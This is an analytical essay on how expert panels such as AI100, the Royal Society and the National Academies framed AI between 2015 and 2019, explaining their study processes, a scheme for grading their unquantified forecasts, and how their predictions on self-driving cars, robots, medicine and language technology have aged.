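# How learned society panels framed AI risk from 2015 to 2019, and how those framings aged

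## Which panels reported on AI between 2015 and 2019, and how are such reports made?

A learned society is a membership body of scholars or professionals that also advises the public. A national academy is a learned society with elected members and a recognised role in advising its country's government. In Britain, the Royal Society, founded in 1660, has that role for the sciences, and the British Academy for the humanities and social sciences. The United States has three national academies, for science, engineering and medicine, which publish together as the National Academies. An 1863 Act of Congress established the oldest. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a learned society for a single field, with about 4,000 members.

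Between 2015 and 2019, these bodies and a few standing expert panels that work in a similar way told the public and governments what to expect from artificial intelligence (AI) and what to worry about. Much of what they wrote can now be checked, although some of them looked as far ahead as 2030 or later. Their framing matters as well as their individual predictions, because a panel can get its facts right and still frame the subject badly. Framing here means what each panel counted as the problem, whom it pictured as affected, and what it left out.

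### The field as the panels found it

Most of the AI the panels considered was machine learning, meaning software that learns how to do a task from examples. Older programs followed rules written by a programmer. The excitement came from one branch, deep learning, which uses neural networks. These are models made of many simple connected units, arranged in layers, with each layer combining details from the one below into something more abstract. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, by a margin that startled specialists. The Royal Society's working group noted in *Machine learning* (2017) that accuracy on one image-labelling challenge had risen from 72% in 2010 to 96% in 2015, surpassing human performance on that challenge, but that people were still considerably better at visual recognition in general. JASON, a group of scientists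 who advise the US government, wrote that the "broad and unforeseen successes" of neural networks since 2010 had "jolted" the field, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

Public alarm rose over the same years. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on why people might be unable to control machines much more capable than they are. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had already said AI was probably our biggest existential threat. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, years before most specialists had expected a machine to play at that level.

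The alarm and the achievements concerned different kinds of machine. AlphaGo is narrow AI, a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match skilled people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Bostrom wrote about machines nobody had built. The Royal Society's working group described machine learning as narrow AI because each system learns a particular function from particular data.

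That description soon began to fit less well. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that processes the words of a passage in parallel, which lets it make good use of large amounts of computing power. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model built as a transformer. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and people can use it for many tasks without rebuilding it for each one. GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs and made rough attempts at translation and summary, though nobody had trained it specifically for either. OpenAI achieved this largely by scaling, which means improving AI with more computing power and data and relying less on new designs.

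### How a panel report comes about

The National Academies describe their procedure in more detail than most bodies do. According to the December 2016 version of their page *Our Study Process*, more than 6,000 experts a year sit on study committees without pay, and the Academies produce 200 to 300 reports.

A study begins with its charge, a written statement of what the panel will study, for whom and over what period. Staff and board members agree on the charge with the sponsor, usually a federal agency, before anyone chooses the panel. A governing committee must then approve it, and often asks for changes or occasionally rejects a study. Once the charge and the budget are final, the sponsor has no control over the work.

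The National Science Foundation sponsored the study behind the National Academies' *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017). The study's published charge was to consider what drives automation, which jobs it might affect and how soon, and to set out a research agenda. The co-chairs, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, noted in their preface that the charge did not include making policy recommendations.

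According to the Royal Society's *Project scope*, a core group of eight experts met over the summer of 2015 to draft terms of reference, which the Society's Council approved in September. The terms covered uses of machine learning over the next five to ten years, with a focus on the UK. They excluded robotics and drones, employment, and automated decisions inside government, on the grounds that other bodies were studying those topics. The finished report still has a section on the future of work.

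Academies staff then collect nominations and propose a slate of members, which the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves provisionally and the public can comment on. Staff look for the right expertise and a balance of views, and they screen candidates for conflicts of interest, such as a financial stake. A firm opinion does not count as a conflict, and members are expected to have opinions.

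It was hard to separate independent AI experts from people with a stake in the industry during those years. The Royal Society's working group had 14 members, who declared any conflicts of interest and served as individuals. One was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Three more, all professors of machine learning or a related subject, took posts at DeepMind, Amazon and Uber during the project. A panel without such people would have had fewer conflicts of interest but known less about where the technology was going.

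Committees then gather evidence, mostly in public. The workforce committee held a two-day public workshop with speakers from companies, universities and government. The Royal Society had the polling firm Ipsos MORI survey the public about machine learning, and found that only 9% of people recognised the term.

National Academies panels draft their reports in private, which the Academies say is to keep out political and sponsor influence. Drafts stay confidential even after the report is released. Panels aim for consensus, meaning that every author agrees to every statement, but a member who cannot agree has the right to publish a dissent. Under the Academies' present rules, a draft goes out for review only after all its authors have said they are satisfied with it.

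The reviewers are outside experts, and the committee does not learn who wrote which comment. They check the evidence, the argument and whether the draft answers its charge "without exceeding it" (National Academies, *Principles and practices that guide our work*). The committee must answer every comment but may reject any of them, and independent monitors examine the answers. Nine people reviewed the workforce report, including the labour economist David Autor and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but they were not asked to endorse its conclusions.

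Four people reviewed the Royal Society's report before the Council approved it. One of them, the philosopher Tom Simpson, had been in the core group that drafted the terms of reference. Three other members of that group had joined the working group that produced the report.

In the last step, the Academies send the final text to the sponsor, who cannot suggest changes, and publish the report with the reviewers' names.

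Some publications that look like consensus reports are records of what speakers said at a workshop. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Johnson and Grumbling, 2019) summarizes a workshop that the National Academies held for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The volume carries the Academies' name and went through review, but the Academies state that neither they nor the other participants endorse the speakers' opinions. A bad forecast in such a volume should therefore be attributed only to the speaker who made it.

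AAAI used a more open process for *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, a research plan edited by Gil and Selman (2019) with the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. The organisers ran three workshops between November 2018 and January 2019. Participants set milestones at five, ten and fifteen years towards 20-year goals. The organisers presented a preliminary version to more than 500 people at AAAI's conference, then invited anyone in the field to comment on drafts. This process lets many researchers contribute but doesn't provide a reviewer from outside the field. The field had an interest in the result, since the roadmap's main request was for sustained federal money for AI research.

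### From Asilomar to AI100

The best-known report came from AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which is based at Stanford University but grew out of an inquiry by AAAI, a learned society. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants, nearly all of them AI researchers. AAAI wanted them to consider the prospect of machines reaching or surpassing "human-level" abilities, and to separate myth from real possibility in the public's anxieties.

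The panel split into groups on long-term fears, on nearer problems, and on law and ethics. After some months of email and telephone calls the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new way of altering genes. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the parallel but noted that the biologists had met amid a moratorium on fast-moving research, whereas AI scientists openly called the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing.

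Their short interim report records overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The long-term group proposed telling the public why scientists felt comfortable about these risks. The panel still saw value in research on how to verify what complex systems will do. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was.

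The other groups stayed closer to existing technology. They discussed privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, and who is liable when an autonomous system does costly damage. They also raised the possibility of malicious software that learns about its victims and acts in secret, and asked what it would mean for people to deal with machines that appear to care about them.

Both chairs later described the panel with a different emphasis. Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, a general feeling in 2009 that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action. He added that many AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, summed up the panel's long-term finding as "differences" over the rise of superintelligence.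 The 2009 text gives little sense of a division, though a group of 25 can be sceptical on the whole and still be divided.

Horvitz concluded that one study could not deal with the questions the panel had raised. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford, which accepted that June. Horvitz (2014) explained in *Reflections and Framing* that he chose a university as the most stable host for work on that timescale. An endowment funds the programme. His memo proposed 18 topics, including warfare, criminal uses and loss of control of AI systems. A Standing Committee oversees the programme and recruits a new Study Panel every five years. Sheila McIlraith, who took part in the Asilomar study, chairs the committee today.

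Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, give a first-hand account of the first panel. Barbara Grosz of Harvard chaired the Standing Committee, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired the panel. When the project launched in December 2014, they expected to have several years to shape it, but within months public interest in AI had grown so much that the committee shortened the schedule.

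To keep the task manageable, AI100 limited *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) to daily life in cities over 15 years, with a focus on North America. This excluded military uses. The 17 panel members brainstormed online from late 2015, drafted their sections in one day at a conference in February 2016, revised them over the following months and settled the main messages at a meeting in July. The report came out on 1 September. Grosz and Stone concede that the haste left the panel less varied in geography and discipline than they had wanted. Fifteen of the 17 members worked in the United States or Canada. They describe no anonymous outside review of the kind that the National Academies require.

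AI100 therefore lacks two marks of a national academy, an elected membership and formal outside review. It still belongs in the comparison because it began as a AAAI project, its panel answered a written charge, and it addressed the public and governments. Other bodies also relied on it. Gil and Selman took their definition of AI from the 2016 report and referred readers to it for the state of the art. JASON qualifies on similar grounds because it is a standing group of scientists whom the government asks for advice.

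### The reports side by side

JASON wrote *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) for the Department of Defense. The report is unusual in naming general AI in its title. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, Crafts, Ghahramani and colleagues (2018) summarised existing research for the Royal Society and the British Academy. They drew on a longer review of the same title by the consultancy Frontier Economics (2018), which examined the sources and assumptions behind competing claims about jobs.

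The table gives each report's horizon, the date up to which its expectations are meant to hold, where the panel had one.

| Report | Country | Date | Charge | Horizon | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 | US | September 2016 | Advances in AI and their influence on life in a typical North American city | 2030 | 17 members: AI researchers from universities and companies, with scholars of law, politics, policy and economics |
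| JASON | US | January 2017 | The state of AI research and its potential use by the Department of Defense | Present state and potential uses | Scientists belonging to JASON |
| National Academies, on the workforce | US | 2017 | Effects of automation and information technology on US workers; a research agenda | No set date | 13 members from computer science, economics and social science |
| Royal Society, on machine learning | UK | April 2017 | The potential of machine learning and the barriers to it, mainly in the UK | 5 to 10 years | 14 members, mostly professors of computing, statistics and related subjects |
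| Crafts and colleagues, for the Royal Society and British Academy | UK | September 2018 | A synthesis of the evidence on AI and work | Past evidence and other people's projections | Four fellows of the two academies |
| Johnson and Grumbling, for the National Academies | US | 2019 | A workshop on AI in cyber attack and defence | No set date | Two rapporteurs; a committee of seven planned the workshop |
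| Gil and Selman, for AAAI and the Computing Community Consortium | US | August 2019 | Priorities for US research in AI | 20 years | 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners |

The panels differed in how far they meant to predict the future. The National Academies' workforce committee wrote that it was not aiming to do so. AI100's Standing Committee did see prediction as an aim of its series, and hoped that later readers would learn from the first report's "failures and successes" in prediction.

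The first four reports in the table came out before Google's researchers published the transformer, so it would be unfair to fault those panels for missing it. Gil and Selman's roadmap appeared six months after GPT-2, but its last workshop ended on 18 January 2019, four weeks before OpenAI announced the model. It is harder to judge whether the panels should have expected scaling to keep producing gains, because the Royal Society's group had credited recent progress to more data and computing power as well as better algorithms.

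Some of the same people worked on several of these seven reports, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent panels would be. Horvitz commissioned the Asilomar study, founded AI100 and sat on its Standing Committee, and served on the workforce committee. He also helped plan the cybersecurity workshop and reviewed its proceedings. Mitchell attended Asilomar, sat on the AI100 Standing Committee and co-chaired the workforce study with Brynjolfsson, who was on AI100's panel. Five of that panel's 17 members had taken part in the Asilomar study. Selman co-chaired both the Asilomar study and the 2019 roadmap. In Britain, the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani helped draft the Royal Society's terms of reference, joined its working group and co-wrote the 2018 synthesis.

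All seven reports in the table are in English, five from the United States and two from Britain. Other bodies also worked on AI in this period. The Chinese Academy of Engineering ran a study called "AI 2.0", the Pontifical Academy of Sciences took up the subject in Rome, and the Australian Council of Learned Academies reported in 2019. The engineers' association IEEE issued successive versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* from 2016 to 2019. The seven reports focus mostly on their own countries, so any assessment of them covers only American and British advice, much of it from people who knew one another.

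## How can a report that gave no probabilities be scored fairly?

The overview of AI100's 2016 report contains the sentence "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace." It has no probability, no date and no measure of "commonplace", and the panels worded many of their other expectations similarly. Anyone who grades such a sentence ten years later has to decide what it meant, and can easily pick a meaning that fits a verdict they have already reached.

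Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead but found it hard to learn much from them, because forecasters had used vague words, rarely said how sure they were, and rarely left a simple baseline for comparison. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder because nobody specified how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Muehlhauser adds that some vague forecasts can still be checked because every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. For the others, a grader has to state which reading they chose and show how much the verdict depends on it.

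### The grading scheme

The grader first extracts a claim that events could prove true or false. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, warn that people tend to interpret an opponent's claim broadly and their own narrowly, and recommend looking for "the most reasonable empirical version of the argument". They count anything that narrows a reader's expectations as a prediction, including conditional and negative statements. By that test, a panel that told the public not to expect something was also making a prediction.

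The choice of claims can also distort the score. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series of evaluations, uses a convenience sample and acknowledges that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. A grader of panel reports could introduce a similar bias by picking only the sentences that now look foolish. It is fairer to take claims from summaries and overviews, where panels put what they most wanted readers to remember.

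Next, the grader decides what would make each claim true, as far as possible without considering what happened later. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who published forecasts with stated confidence, gave 70% to "impressive transfer learning", which roughly meant a system carrying over what it learned in one task to another. He later found the phrase under-specified and relied on experts' feedback to mark the forecast false. The grader also gives little credit for a correct claim that hardly any informed person would have disputed. Brundage had given 95% to there being no human-level AI, and he marked that forecast correct with the comment "Freebie".

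The grader then notes the claim's horizon and gives it one of five grades.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | Events met the condition within the horizon |
| Partly right | The panel had the direction right but the scale, date or place wrong |
| Wrong | The horizon passed without the event, or something happened that the panel had ruled out |
| Still open | The horizon has not passed and events have not settled the claim |
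| Untestable | No observation could settle the claim, or it depended on a condition that never came about |

Sentences with "could" tend to fall in the last row. AI100 wrote that AI applications "could improve health outcomes and the quality of life for millions", and it is hard to imagine an outcome that would contradict this.

Framing gets a separate verdict, because a panel can be right on each point and still give readers the wrong picture. AI100 sorted its expectations into eight domains, from transportation to entertainment. Its panel could have been right about all eight and still misled readers if the largest effects fell outside them. The grader also has to ask who was responsible for an omission. AI100's Standing Committee set the scope that left out military uses, so that gap counts against the report's framing but not against the panel's judgement. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*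 is a recent precedent for this separation. It scored the quantitative predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, in a spreadsheet and commented on the rest of the text separately.

### Claims that run to 2030

AI100's panel was writing about life up to 2030, so in December 2026 some of its claims have up to four years left. A claim that something will happen by 2030 can already be right but can't yet be wrong. The reverse is true of a claim that something will *not* happen by then. Counting only the settled claims therefore overrates a panel that predicted new developments and underrates one that predicted their absence. A single percentage of claims "right so far" would mix these two effects.

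### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Someone who has used chatbots for years will find clues in a 2016 report that its panel had little reason to notice. A scorer can guard against this by asking, for every miss, what evidence was public when the panel wrote. The answer affects how much blame the panel deserves, but a sensible claim that turned out wrong still counts as wrong.

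A report without probabilities is best checked against what other informed people predicted at about the same time, because they didn't know the outcome either. For self-driving cars, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who sat on the AI100 panel, provides an unusually good comparison. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reprints the dated predictions he published on that day. He expected a first, restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city no earlier than 2021, services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and services in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. So someone with much the same evidence as the panel could expect a slow spread. The comparison is imperfect because Brooks had sixteen more months than the panel to watch the industry, and he had also put his name to the report that said "soon" about self-driving cars.

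### The example in numbers

A Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages about 0.33.

Suppose that "will" in the sentence about autonomous transportation means 95%. If the grader judges the outcome true, the score is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, which is almost perfect. If the grader judges it false, the score is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, which is close to the worst possible. Other readings of "will" give these scores:

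| Reading of "will" | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 66% | 0.1156 | 0.4356 |

Reading "will" as 80% instead of 95% takes about 0.26 off the score for a miss. Changing the verdict from false to true takes off 0.90. The meaning of "commonplace" therefore affects the score much more than the meaning of "will".

Brooks's predictions suggest two possible definitions of "commonplace". By his count, Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, served five major US cities in 2025, and he expected it to reach ten in 2026. If ten cities are enough, the panel's sentence scores 0.0025. If the threshold is 50 of the 100 biggest cities, the sentence scores 0.9025 when "soon" means within ten years, and can't be scored yet when "soon" means by 2030. The scorer must also decide whether Waymo's cars count as "autonomous", because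 its remote staff can give them instructions.

The stricter definition fits the report better. The report was about a typical North American city, and the AI100 panel also said that people in cities would own fewer cars and live further from work. A service in only a few places could hardly cause those changes.

Even a score of 0.9025 on one claim would be weak evidence of bad forecasting. A forecaster who says 95% twenty times and is right nineteen times is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.0475, although the one miss scores 0.9025.

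### How readers turn words into numbers

Some evidence supports reading "will" as slightly less than certain. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) gave people dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants were less inclined to choose the killing when the text said an outcome "will" follow than when it gave the chance as 100%. Such dilemmas are very different from technology reports, but Shou and colleagues also cite work by Teigen and Filkuková suggesting that many people use "will" for what they expect, without meaning it is certain.

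People disagree far more over "likely" and "unlikely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people, about half of them in Australia, eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the authors had meant. They scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the phrase's official range by the total span of the two ranges. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points of a 19-point span, an overlap of 53%. The overlap averaged 32% when readers saw the words alone and 66% when the numbers were in brackets beside the phrase. Putting the numbers behind a link or in a pop-up note helped much less.

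Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means. Of 19 avalanche forecasters questioned for *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, ten took it to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche, possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high. A panel writing about a rare disaster could likewise use "likely" to mean "likelier than anyone should accept". Averages can hide this spread. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that pooled 24 studies, "very likely" averaged 84%, but answers varied widely both between studies and within them.

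Some advisory bodies publish a key that gives a probability range for each term they use. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% for NATO. The IPCC's scale dates from 2010, so the AI panels had a model to copy, but AI100's panel used "likely" repeatedly without a key. Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, attached ranges to words in their 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, where one answer option read "Likely (61-80%)" (AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*).

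Muehlhauser mentions a proposed method for inferring probabilities from a forecaster's wording, but wants more validation before relying on it. That caution seems right, given how much readers differ in interpreting such wording. It is better to grade the panels' claims with the five verbal grades and use Brier scores only for forecasters who stated numbers.

### Earlier attempts to score AI forecasts

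Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, and about a third of the predictions classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Only 15 predictions had failed, and the dates for most of the rest had not yet arrived, so the study tested agreement between forecasters more than their accuracy. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

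That last finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for predictions that rested on "expert authority", which described how someone had arrived at a date. Several people, including Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In a post of the same title, Sotala (2016) attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data, and noted that Grace found it because he and Armstrong had made the data public.

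The same data show how much the rule for reading a prediction can matter. AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries from its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which left 65 predictions and did not change the median date of 2030. It then dated each statement by the year from which the speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and the median became 2037. Under the midpoint rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can end up 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

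AI Impacts' 2016 survey was easier to score because respondents gave numerical forecasts. For each of 32 tasks, they gave the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, do it within a year. Levermore (2023) checked public evidence for each task and computed a Brier score from the median answers. When the scoring date fell between two of the forecast years, Levermore used the lower probability, so a task given 10% at three years and 50% at ten counted as 10% after five and a half. Levermore also tested whether the experts would have scored better if all their predicted times had been shorter or longer by a factor of 1.5. Even with the careful definitions, Levermore was uncertain how many tasks had been achieved, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

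Brooks's scorecard is the longest-running of these efforts. His 2018 predictions cover self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. In each, he predicts that something will happen by a given year, no earlier than a given year, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. He has reviewed them every January without changing the original wording, and has promised to continue until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up pretty well but were overall "a little too optimistic". In mid-2026 he stopped using the long tables and settled seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 early, which left 19 open. He was confident, for example, that Waymo could not go from ten cities to fifty during 2027.

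Few experts have let their predictions be checked this closely, but Brooks grades his own, and their format favors him. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date comes true even if it never happens. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but still expects to mark them "not wrong". In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted event but depend on people behind the scenes. He uses it to dispute that Waymo has delivered what the industry promised. He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and counts language models as a correct prediction, although they are themselves a form of deep learning. A stricter grader would probably have marked that prediction partly right.

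### Advice or prophecy

A panel member could fairly object that this scoring treats advice as prediction. In the preface to its 2016 report, AI100's Standing Committee describes the purpose of its studies as "expert-informed guidance". A good warning may also look like a false alarm afterwards if governments act on it. The scheme partly allows for these problems. It doesn't grade recommendations, and it counts a warning as untestable if there is evidence that people heeded it and no way to tell what would have happened otherwise.

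But advice depends on expectations, which can be wrong. The same preface offers the report to governments to help them plan and to industry to help guide its spending. The AI100 panel wrote that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete. A city council that believed this had a reason to build fewer car parks and perhaps to postpone a tram line. If self-driving cars come fifteen years late, the error will have hurt the city, whether or not the panel thought it was forecasting.

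The complaint that such scoring is unfair is stronger for the National Academies' workforce committee, which said it was not making predictions, than for AI100, which invited later readers to check its record. A fair score for the committee would cover only the expectations it stated outright and its choice of what to study.

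## What did the panels expect AI to be able to do?

AI100's panel published more forecasts than any other group of the period, so most of the grades at the end of this section are for its forecasts. This partly penalizes the panel for being specific. The Royal Society's group mostly wrote about what machine learning "could" do, and the AAAI roadmap was a research plan, so errors in either are harder to identify.

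### Self-driving cars and drones

The AI100 panel's best-known expectation in its 2016 report was that self-driving vehicles would soon be common and would end traffic jams. In the transport chapter, the panel also expected self-driving trucks, delivery vehicles and flying vehicles. It thought that once the hardware was safe enough, these vehicles might arrive so suddenly that the public would need time to adjust.

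The panel was extrapolating from a decade of rapid progress. In 2004 no team finished the desert race for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By 2016 Google's test cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles. The panel expected software to surpass people at the sensing needed for driving "in the near future", with better planning to follow. It also cited a press report that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020. It didn't dispute that date, and went on to describe what would follow if the cars spread at the predicted speed.

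Self-driving cars have spread far more slowly than expected. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020. By November 2025 it had about 2,500 cars in the few cities Rodney Brooks counted, while the United States had more than 280 million registered vehicles. Baidu runs driverless taxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Some large competitors gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

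In Waymo's published safety analyses, its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable roads. The company's own staff wrote much of this work, but it supports the panel's view that cars would become better drivers than people, at least where Waymo operates. The panel was wrong about how soon such cars would reach ordinary cities.

Could anyone have known that in 2016? A short calculation gives one reason for doubt. If a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile on average, the chance that it drives *n* miles without any is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet needed roughly

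3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Google's 1.5 million miles were about half of one per cent of that. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, published this calculation in April 2016, before the panel had finished its report. The result didn't stop companies from starting small, but it did make a rapid national rollout hard to justify.

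The claim about traffic jams has a different weakness. The panel stated it confidently in the overview, where most readers would see it, but wrote in the transport chapter that the effect on total car use was hard to predict. Total mileage could rise, because empty cars would make trips of their own and people might accept longer journeys, and more mileage would be unlikely to end congestion.

Delivery drones and driverless trucks exist, but on a small scale. Amazon, Wing and Zipline fly parcels to customers in some American suburbs. Aurora, a trucking company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. The panel did not expect flying quadcopters to become a common means of transport by 2030, and it thought most vehicles would still look and work much like those of 2016.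 Both forecasts look safe with four years to go.

### Robots in homes and hospitals

The same panel was much more cautious about household robots. It noted that early hopes for them had mostly gone unmet. People owned sixteen million Roomba vacuum cleaners, but real homes have steps and stairs, reliable hardware was hard to build, and there was little demand for the other home robots on sale. The panel expected special-purpose robots to deliver packages, clean offices and improve security, but it thought costs would limit them to narrow uses for the foreseeable future. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, which may partly explain the panel's caution.

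The chapter gives one approximate date, which concerns robots in the home. Cheap, safe robot arms had recently reached hundreds of laboratories, and the panel thought the resulting research on handling objects would be applicable in the home "perhaps around 2025". In October 2025, the company 1X opened orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot, with a remote human operator available for chores it could not do alone. The date was about right if "applicable" includes a robot that still needs human help with some chores.

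The panel expected hospital robots that could bring supplies to the right room but would need someone to unload them. It expected smart devices to help older people at home with cooking, but to help with dressing and using the toilet only "if robot manipulation capabilities improve sufficiently", which they have not yet done.

A Chinese article expressed a similar preference for vehicles over humanoids. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan Yunhe (2016) wrote that most robots modelled on living creatures had failed in use, citing a four-legged "mechanical mule" that the US military had tried before returning to unmanned vehicles. Pan was affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Engineering, but he wrote the article alone, so it is weaker evidence of the Academy's views than a panel report would be.

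AI100's panel used its research chapter to give a good explanation of why robots had progressed slowly. Deep learning had succeeded with large sets of labelled data, which are hard to collect for robots. Learning by trial and error needs fewer labels, but a robot that learns this way may damage itself or hurt someone. Self-driving cars are robots with the same two problems, but the panel did not apply the argument to them in its transport chapter.

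### Medicine and teaching

In medicine, the panel predicted that the next fifteen years would "probably not bring fully automated radiology", a forecast many AI researchers of the time would have called timid. It expected software to sort scans by urgency or give a second opinion, while a radiologist would still have to look at them. It reasoned that recognising a liver is easy, but judging whether a slightly darker smudge in it might be cancer is hard, and that strict rules govern such judgements. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, but radiologists still had plenty of work.

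The Royal Society's group was somewhat bolder, and expected machine learning to do well at many tasks that involve finding patterns in scans, heart traces and records, given the right data. One of its examples was a Google system, trained on 128,000 photographs of the back of the eye, that diagnosed diabetic eye disease about as accurately as ophthalmologists. A year after the report came out, the Food and Drug Administration approved a different company's system for detecting the disease without a specialist reading the image. The Society's forecast fits this narrow, well-defined task better than it fits medicine in general.

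Both the Society and Pan also pointed to IBM's Watson, which searched medical papers and patient records to suggest cancer treatments. Pan thought Watson was already changing how doctors diagnose and treat cancer. But Watson found few lasting customers, and IBM sold most of its health business in 2022. Watson worked with text, which suggests that the panels did not always underrate AI that processes text.

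AI100's panel expected the use of AI tutors to grow substantially by 2030, but didn't expect them to replace teachers. It observed that schools had been slow to adopt them because they lacked money and solid evidence that the tutors helped. AI tutoring has grown, but the panel had pictured separate systems for separate subjects, whereas students now ask general-purpose chatbots about any subject. Khan Academy, an online education charity, built the tutor it launched in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4. The panel also pictured virtual reality lessons and a growing role for large online courses. Online courses became ordinary, especially after the pandemic closed schools in 2020, but virtual reality is still rare in classrooms.

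### Conversation and creative work

The panel predicted developments in entertainment well. It expected people to talk with robots and other systems, in a limited way at first and then in a more human-like way, and it expected these systems to display something like emotion and empathy. It also expected better tools to help amateurs make high-quality music, film and dance. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, conversation has become the normal way to use AI. Several companies sell chatbots as companions, and anyone can generate a picture, a song or a short film from a written description.

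Elsewhere in the report, the panel wrote that people would probably concentrate on work that machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". This fits poorly with its forecast for entertainment. The panel seems to have imagined software that helps a person compose rather than software that composes when asked.

"Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030" was right about the general direction of language technology. It described language processing as fast becoming a commodity for the major languages, expected real-time translation soon, and noted that research was moving towards systems that could hold a conversation. But it listed language processing as one of eleven "hot" research areas, alongside crowdsourcing and the Internet of Things, with no indication that it would soon supply the main tool for tutoring, translation, programming and much else.

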